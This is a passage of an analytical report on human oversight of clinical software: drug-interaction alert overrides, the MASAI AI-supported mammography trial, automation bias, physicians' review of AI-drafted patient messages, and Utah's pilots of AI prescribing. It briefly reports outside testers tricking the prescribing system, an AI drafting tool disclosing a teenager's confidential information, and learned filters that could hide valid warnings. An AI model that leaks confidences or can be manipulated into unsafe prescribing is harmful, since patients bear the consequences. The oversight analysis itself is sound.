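The finding on tiering conflicts less with Paterno's results than it seems to. The review excluded hard stops, so it has no bearing on Paterno's 100% figure. It also counted alerts as tiered even if they only showed how risky an override would be, and the Brigham switch suggests that a coloured label does little by itself. Tiers are more likely to matter when they change what doctors have to do, as they did when Level 3 alerts stopped interrupting them.

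Acceptance rates from different studies are also hard to compare because some researchers count clicks in the alert window, while others look for a later change in the patient's record. One study that used both methods got 18% from clicks and 47% from records. A doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose, which counts as an override by the first method and acceptance by the second. But the second method can overcount acceptance, since the doctor might have lowered the dose anyway.

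### When overriding is the right answer

Overriding an alert can be the right clinical decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or may be stopping one as they start the other. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. A doctor who answered every alert correctly would therefore override 91% of them, about the same rate as in the hospitals described above.

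*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that an even smaller share of medication alerts, 7.3% of 382, were clinically relevant, although the researchers chose drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts. Alerts labelled "severe" aren't always relevant either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88% of them, and when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2%. Half of the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner, and the software raised false alarms partly because it searched for overlapping drugs over too long a period. Shortening that period would probably help more than asking doctors to pay closer attention to the alerts.

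Across the studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts alone. An average override rate, whether for one hospital or the whole field, is therefore a very poor measure of safety.

Researchers have to read patients' records to find out whether overrides hurt anyone. Researchers at Brigham did this for 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists judged each override against criteria written in advance and found 82% appropriate. Possible or definite injuries from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

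Most of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug. In the one life-threatening case, a patient whose heart rhythm was already abnormal received a new drug despite an interaction alert, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers could not establish that the drug combination was responsible.

Results outside intensive care look worse. ECRI's *Researchers Examine Overrides of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2014) summarises a study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, in which more than 30% of overrides put patients at significant risk. The practices had already limited their alerts to more meaningful ones, which may be why a larger share of the overrides were dangerous.

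A doctor's stated reason for overriding an alert is not always reliable evidence that the override was safe. At the Saudi hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 33%. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of such monitoring in patients' records in only 36% of the cases where the doctor had promised it.

### Who decides what is severe

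Graded alerts depend on severity ratings, which experts disagree about. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through different commercial databases in 2026. One database classed 45% of the interactions it found as major, and another classed only 5.5% as major. A hospital that interrupted doctors only for major interactions would give them 343 warnings with the first database and 64 with the second.

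Paterno describes a similar disagreement over the painkiller tramadol and the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine. One reference work listed no interaction between them, while another listed a major one because of a risk of seizures. The hospital group put the pair in its middle tier.

Some hospitals revise the severity ratings themselves. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, report that an expert panel at one medical centre downgraded 99 of its 201 most frequent interaction alerts. This takes expert time that small hospitals may not have, and an alert that is wrongly downgraded is misrouted. The Johns Hopkins researchers cite a study of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, in which limiting alerts to the most obvious drugs would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia.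 Those patients' risk also came from factors that the drug list did not include.

### Better tests and learned filters

The strongest evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, with 9,887 patients admitted in 2018 and 2019. The units switched in random order to a system that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. The researchers measured which drugs patients received, which avoids the problems with override rates. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the number of high-risk combinations patients received fell by 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%.

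Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that monitoring improved when doctors could not avoid a risky combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers also published lists of which combinations need alerts and which don't, so other units can use them.

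However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The new system introduced them in the other four, so the 12% combines the benefit of removing unimportant alerts with the benefit of adding important ones. The result is therefore clearer evidence for choosing alerts well than for reducing their number.

Newer systems use machine learning to decide when to warn. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested one called MedGuard in 2025. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.3% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts, far more than in most of the older studies. But the study had no comparison group. Doctors could also accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier than giving up a drug and may not protect the patient.

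*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reported in 2026 that a learned system called MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rule-based one at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the second figure is per alert, the total number of changes would have fallen by about 92%, and whether patients were safer would depend on which changes disappeared. Learned systems can also find errors that the rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts.

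The 2026 review that described the British nurses found that tiering and learned filters had both proved feasible only in single-site studies. Learned filters carry an extra risk because they are trained on prescribers' past responses. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians dismiss valid warnings along with false ones. A filter could learn from those responses to hide valid warnings too. Doctors would then override fewer alerts, which would improve the hospital's figures, but dangerous prescriptions would go through without a warning.

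## Mammograms read by one or two radiologists

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, provides the best evidence on what happens to patients when software is used to decide how many people examine a case. Software scored more than 50,000 mammograms (breast X-rays), and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read each one.

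Most organised screening programmes in Europe use double reading, a form of uniform review in which two radiologists look at every mammogram. As *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains, if both suspect cancer, or if they disagree, a discussion usually settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading takes a lot of specialist time, nearly all of it spent on healthy women. In the MASAI trial, standard double reading found cancer in only 5 of every 1,000 women.

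### How the trial assigned readers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer randomly assigned women at four sites to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading from April 2021 to December 2022. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 according to how likely it was to show cancer.

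| Score | Radiologists who read it | Software marks suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No |
| 8–9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the software's score from the start but were told to keep its marks hidden until they had finished their own reading. For roughly the top 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women, so they were not automatically accepting the software's strongest warnings.

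The software's settings should have put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. Another 0.7% got no score and went to two radiologists as usual. About 92% of the examinations in the AI group therefore went to only one radiologist, and the total number of readings was 44% lower than under standard double reading.

### What happened to the women

The main risk of using fewer readers is missing more cancers. The researchers measured this by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but the radiologist missed them, while others grew later.

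Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, with interval cancers counted as misses. Specificity is again the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the data had to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

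| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the 20% margin. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading, but not whether it prevents any interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

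Some publicity, such as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, went further than this and said that AI had been shown for the first time to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls the fall in interval cancers nonsignificant.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of it may come from overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so apart from chance, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that would have gone unnoticed for at least two years under double reading. Some of those women will have gained from earlier treatment,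 and others may have been overdiagnosed.

The types of extra cancer are fairly reassuring. Most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

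Other experts have questioned how far the results apply elsewhere. In *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said that the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with radiologists of moderate to high experience. Wendie Berg, one of three US radiologists interviewed in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), pointed out that the trial covered a single round of screening, so the benefit might not last. Amy Patel, another of the three, noted that US mammograms usually have just one reader. MASAI's rule would add a second reader there for the highest scores and take none away, which is a different change from the one the trial tested.

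### What produced the gain

The AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most of its mammograms had one reader, all the readers could see the software's scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. Removing a second reader is unlikely by itself to increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detections probably came from using the software.

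An earlier Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss fits this explanation. Two radiologists read every examination with AI support, so the number of readings did not fall, but the detection rate among standard mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. The study compared these women with earlier patients, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

A trial would need a third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the same AI scores and marks, to isolate the effect of unequal review. Any cancers that group found beyond those found in MASAI's AI group would be ones missed by dropping the second reader. A fourth group, with one reader and AI support for every mammogram, would show whether the second reader adds anything even at a score of 10. MASAI had neither group, but it does show that a programme can introduce this software and drop the second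 reader for nine-tenths of women without a detectable loss compared with existing practice.

### A score for cancer, not for harm

Transpara's score tracks the probability of cancer but gives little information about how much harm missing that cancer would do. This limitation matters less in screening than in a hospital that uses one tool for both typos and drug doses, because the main error in screening is always a missed cancer, and any missed cancer could be serious. Still, some cancers are much more dangerous than others, and a second reading is worth more for a fast-growing one.

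MASAI found no clear evidence that the sorting caused dangerous cancers to be missed. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of subtypes with a poorer outlook and the control group had 59, although the researchers report these figures only descriptively. Invasive lobular cancer is a possible exception. It can be hard to see on a mammogram and is more likely than the most common type of breast cancer to appear as an interval cancer. Screening found 31 lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

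The score also misroutes some cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian screening data to test the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist. Some were probably not yet visible, and a second reader would not have helped with those.

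### How a wrong score sways a radiologist

A single reader is a weaker safeguard if the software's output influences that reader's judgment. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

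| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is measured against readings with correct suggestions rather than unaided readings, so it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. The radiologists also had nothing at stake, and the fake AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use.

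In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this difference explains why sensitivity fell, because readers searched less when the software seemed reassuring. But such a small difference seems unlikely to account for most of such a large fall. The readers may have looked at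 the cancers and decided they were harmless.

Readers also became less willing to recall women when the AI wrongly marked healthy images. They correctly cleared 39% of those images with the AI and 21% without it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift when radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

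| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening of the same women | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists seem to have noticed that cancer was common and lowered their threshold for recall, as research on rare targets would predict. The AI used a cut-off that an earlier study had matched to the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, and it moved the radiologists' threshold part of the way back. With its help they found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found. They were most likely to drop a suspicion when the signs were subtle. Part of the fall in Taib's experiment may likewise be a return to normal caution in a test set with unusually many cancers.

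RSNA (2025) reports another eye-tracking study, in which AI support improved detection and drew more of the radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. AI support helps radiologists on some images and harms their reading of others, which matters for graded review.

### The single reader of a low-risk image

If a low-scoring image contains a cancer, the software has largely missed it, so the only radiologist who reads the image is in much the same position as the readers in Taib's experiment. In MASAI, that radiologist saw the low score before studying the image, and no other radiologist read it afterwards.

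Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". A low score should make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score should make them less likely to miss a cancer. But a low score may also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer.

MASAI's totals could hide such losses, because the group screened with AI had 76 more cancers detected overall than the control group. In the Norwegian data, 13% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10. The same share of the 262 cancers found in MASAI's control group would be about 34. If single readers missed the same proportion of these as Taib's readers did, they would miss about 15. That estimate is probably too high, since the software still marked suspicious areas at scores of 8 and 9.

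The researchers can check this directly. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists performed on low-scoring images with and without the AI.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's output. In MASAI, radiologists did this before seeing the AI's marks but not before seeing its scores. Hiding the scores too would be simple, but it might remove some of the benefit on high-scoring images. Marking more areas is another way to reduce misses, but it takes time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in Taib's experiment spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

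### Leaving the lowest scores unread

If a radiologist who sees a low score nearly always agrees with it, the reading adds little protection, and a programme might drop it. A Spanish study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, tried this with the same version of Transpara, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The software classed about two-thirds of the examinations as low-risk, and these counted as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

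The radiologists' workload fell by 64%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so each extra cancer came with about seven extra recalls. Both rates rose with ordinary mammograms but changed little with three-dimensional ones. As in MASAI, the AI support and the sorting were used together. The extra cancers must have come from the third of examinations that people read, so they are no evidence about what was in the other two-thirds.

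Imaging Technology News (2025) describes US data in which the AI's lowest tier held about 58% of ordinary mammograms and 6% of the cancers diagnosed within a year. That 6% can't be compared directly with the 11% of cancers that radiologists missed when they read all the mammograms, because a programme that left the lowest tier unread would miss the 6% as well as any cancers its radiologists overlooked in the other tiers.

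An audit would need a very large sample of unread mammograms to measure how many cancers they contain. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the US proportions hold, there is one cancer for about every 1,600 unread mammograms, so a random sample of 300 would usually contain none. Interval cancers are a better check, but they take two years to appear.

Cut-offs can also become unsuitable when software moves to a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past NHS mammograms, where it caught more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the scores shifted enough that they had to reset the cut-offs. Where a score decides who gets a second reader, or any reader, such a shift changes the level of review some women get without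 anyone having decided to change it.

Many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt AI-supported reading when the final MASAI results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A region can count the examinations at each score every month, which would reveal a shift in the scores long before it showed up in interval cancers.

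## AI-drafted patient messages and AI-issued prescriptions

In breast screening, radiologists read the images themselves after software scores them, whereas a physician reviewing an AI-drafted message or AI-issued prescription checks what the AI has written. Patient messages usually get uniform review, in which a clinician must approve every draft before it goes out. For prescriptions, Utah is trying a different approach that limits which drugs the AI may choose and requires less review as the AI handles more patients.

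### Replies that a physician must approve

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and the clinician can send it, edit it or write a new one.

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI-drafted patient messages. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The errors differed greatly in the harm they could do.

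| Error in the draft | Likely harm if the physician sends it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt drug name | Usually only confusion, unless it resembles the name of another drug |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | A missed or badly timed dose, which the patient can usually put right |
| No mention that the symptoms might mean a blood clot | The clot could travel to the lungs and kill the patient |
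| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, treated as a stomach bug | Coma or death without prompt treatment |

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI-drafted patient messages, and only one physician corrected all four. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five dealt with a child's ketoacidosis, so there is no sign that the physicians were better at catching the most serious errors. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

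Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would count those physicians as careful reviewers even though they missed the error.

The two most dangerous errors were omissions. A reply about stomach viruses contains nothing that looks wrong, so a physician can find the problem only by reading the child's symptoms closely and thinking about what else might cause them. That takes longer than spotting a misspelling. But most of the physicians missed the misspelling too, so more time for the dangerous messages might not have been enough.

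The simulation probably differs from practice in ways that could either raise or lower the share of faults physicians miss. They may have been less careful because no real patient was at risk. But they could miss a larger share in practice if fewer than 22% of drafts are faulty, as people tend to miss more faults when faults are rarer. The study also had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, and a hurried doctor can mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without using AI. The results therefore show that review was weak, but they don't show whether the drafts made care worse.

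### The cost of drafting everything

Uniform review takes up clinicians' time even when the drafts are harmless. The 2025 paper *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analysed the activity logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. It found that the software drafted a reply to every message, but staff never answered 80% of the messages. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. If that figure covers only the messages they answered, they used about 4% of all drafts.

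Replies went out 6.76% faster with the drafts, even though the number of steps rose slightly. Better instructions to the AI raised the share of drafts used from 12% to 20%. A simpler improvement would be to stop drafting replies to messages that don't need one.

The New York results are fairly typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in real clinics, few staff used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent.

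Dartmouth researchers examined how clinicians edit AI drafts in a study presented in July 2026. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, they analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors, and compared AI replies with what clinicians wrote. The AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft was about adjusting her diet, and her physician replaced it with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

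The researchers say that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. That is plausible for long drafts, but they measured how much of the text needed changing and have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would help substantially only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. Adapting the AI to each physician's writing style cut editing by 26%.

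Less editing is an improvement only if the text that physicians leave alone is correct. In Biro's simulation, they were already editing too little. A draft that sounds like the physician checking it might be even harder to question, though neither study tested this.

Graded review of patient messages would sort them by what the patient wrote. A health system could let AI draft answers about appointment times but have a nurse or doctor read any message about a new symptom before seeing a draft. The sorting should not rely on the AI's own diagnosis, because software that mistakes ketoacidosis for a stomach bug would probably also classify the message as low-risk. A crude rule that a clinician reads every message about a vomiting child avoids this problem, but many of those messages will be about actual stomach bugs.

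Drafted replies can also cause harm by revealing confidential information. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 messages about patients aged 12 to 17, some written by a parent or other proxy. GPT-4 correctly identified the proxy 76% of the time, and in fewer than 1% of cases it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. A reply to a routine question could therefore tell a parent something a teenager had told the doctor in confidence, which can't be undone.

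### Two pilots in Utah

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene. Utah's first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. The AI renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time.

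The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. The software also checks the prescription against pharmacy records. If the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, the software must pass the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

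The second pilot, with the company Nolla Health, began on October 5, 2026, and covers new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients upload photos of their faces and the AI recommends a treatment. It may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and anything else goes to a clinician.

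The Doctronic and Nolla pilots both loosen review in three stages. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) describes Doctronic's stages, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's.

| What physicians do | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
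| Approve every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Check a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts of the middle stage differ. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it would cover about the next 500 patients, through about the 600th. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which Doctronic samples 10% of cases, instead of the full review in the agreement.

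These stages have legal force. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its professional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

Utah's design limits which drugs the AI may prescribe, which reduces the consequences of an error. It also bases its stages on a growing record, which provides evidence of how likely an error is.

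### Limiting what the AI may prescribe

Nolla strictly limits which drugs its AI can prescribe. The wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin or fail to work, and the company checks on patients every week. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, comes as a capsule, so the AI can't prescribe it however confident it is. But limiting the drugs doesn't limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistook a skin cancer for acne, the cream might do nothing, and the delay in treating the cancer could be serious.

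Limits of this kind also help against deliberate misuse, which is hard to assess from a record of ordinary patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status report, says that outside testers found potential weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. Hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances even if a user tricks it.

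Doctronic's list is much broader, with about 190 drugs. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it puts melatonin and vitamin D in the same tier as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. In the third stage, physicians would check 5–10% of all renewals, with no requirement to check a larger share of those for dangerous drugs.

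The state has since proposed to grade the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) followed criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, and recommends these changes:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding and other dangers before each refill, and send any "yes" to a physician; require a visit at about day 90, then a physician's review twice a year |
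| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

According to the same memo, Doctronic need not obtain every patient's full medical record, partly because the list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most. That is hard to reconcile with the request in the memo for laboratory results before patients can get several drugs still on the list. Clinical experts reviewed the list and removed some drugs before the launch, so these drugs appear to have been misrouted despite a careful first attempt at sorting.

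The memo also makes a reasonable case against demanding too much. In ordinary practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests. Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths each year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed, though only some of those deaths involve renewals. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription, including its cost.

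### What 100 error-free patients can establish

If physicians find no errors in the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, because an AI with a 3% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 cases. This upper limit falls as physicians review more cases without finding an error.

| Patients without an error | Error rate is probably below | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
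|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

Whether a limit of 3% is good enough depends on how harmful an error would be. It may be acceptable for acne creams, where most errors are mild and a later review can still correct them, but it would be far too high for flecainide. It therefore makes sense for Nolla to have a shorter first stage than Doctronic, but the same reasoning suggests that each of Doctronic's riskier drugs needs a longer record than its vitamins do.

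The pilot would take a long time to build such records. If Doctronic's first 250 patients each renewed one drug and were spread evenly across the list, each drug would have about 1.3 patients. In practice, common drugs will account for most of the renewals and some drugs may have none, so a physician could approve all 250 and learn almost nothing about how the AI handles flecainide, for example.

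A clean record is also weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. An error that happens in one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients and a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250. Most of the protection against such errors has to come from the limit on what the AI may prescribe.

The calculation assumes that physicians notice every error. If they caught only a third, as in Biro's simulation, a record with no detected errors would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 9%. Some errors also become apparent only after review, such as when a side effect appears weeks later.

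Finally, later patients have to resemble the first ones. People who sign up early for an AI prescription may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than later patients, and the state acknowledges in its memo that it doesn't know how users select themselves. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Those tests could support a much lower limit than 100 patients can, but only if the cases resembled real patients and someone could reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

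### The renewal pilot's record so far

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. Counting approval by either physician raised the figure to 97%.

For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 were approved by neither physician. Those 22 aren't necessarily harmful, since a physician may only want one more answer from the patient. But once review drops to a 5–10% sample, most cases like these would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them.

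The 97% agreement rate is also generous. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. A fairer method would also send some approved cases to a second physician. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

Physicians' agreement with the AI is weak evidence of safety, because they also agree when they overlook its errors. The American College of Physicians objected to Utah's plans in June 2026, arguing in part that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Planting faulty recommendations, or asking physicians to decide before they see the AI's answer, would better show how reliable their agreement is.

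The state considers how serious disagreements are as well as how many there are. After about three months, it reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Severity ratings are more useful than an agreement rate, which counts a query about a vitamin the same as a missed sign of bleeding.

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the board's concern about the first stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later stages.

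According to the reply, Doctronic must also demonstrate consistent safety before each loosening. This is a better rule than counting patients, but the agreement only lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and doesn't set levels that the company must reach. The state has at least not rushed, as the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

Once the third stage begins, the sample has to show whether the AI is getting worse. If Doctronic processed 1,000 renewals a month, a 10% sample would contain 100. If the error rate tripled from 0.5% to 1.5%, that sample would still have a 22% chance of containing no errors, and one or two errors would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs would reveal a dangerous change sooner.

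Lighter review also relies more on the company's own diligence, which makes liability important. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and the state's memo proposed removing that clause. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, which gives Nolla a financial reason to look for errors beyond the required sample.

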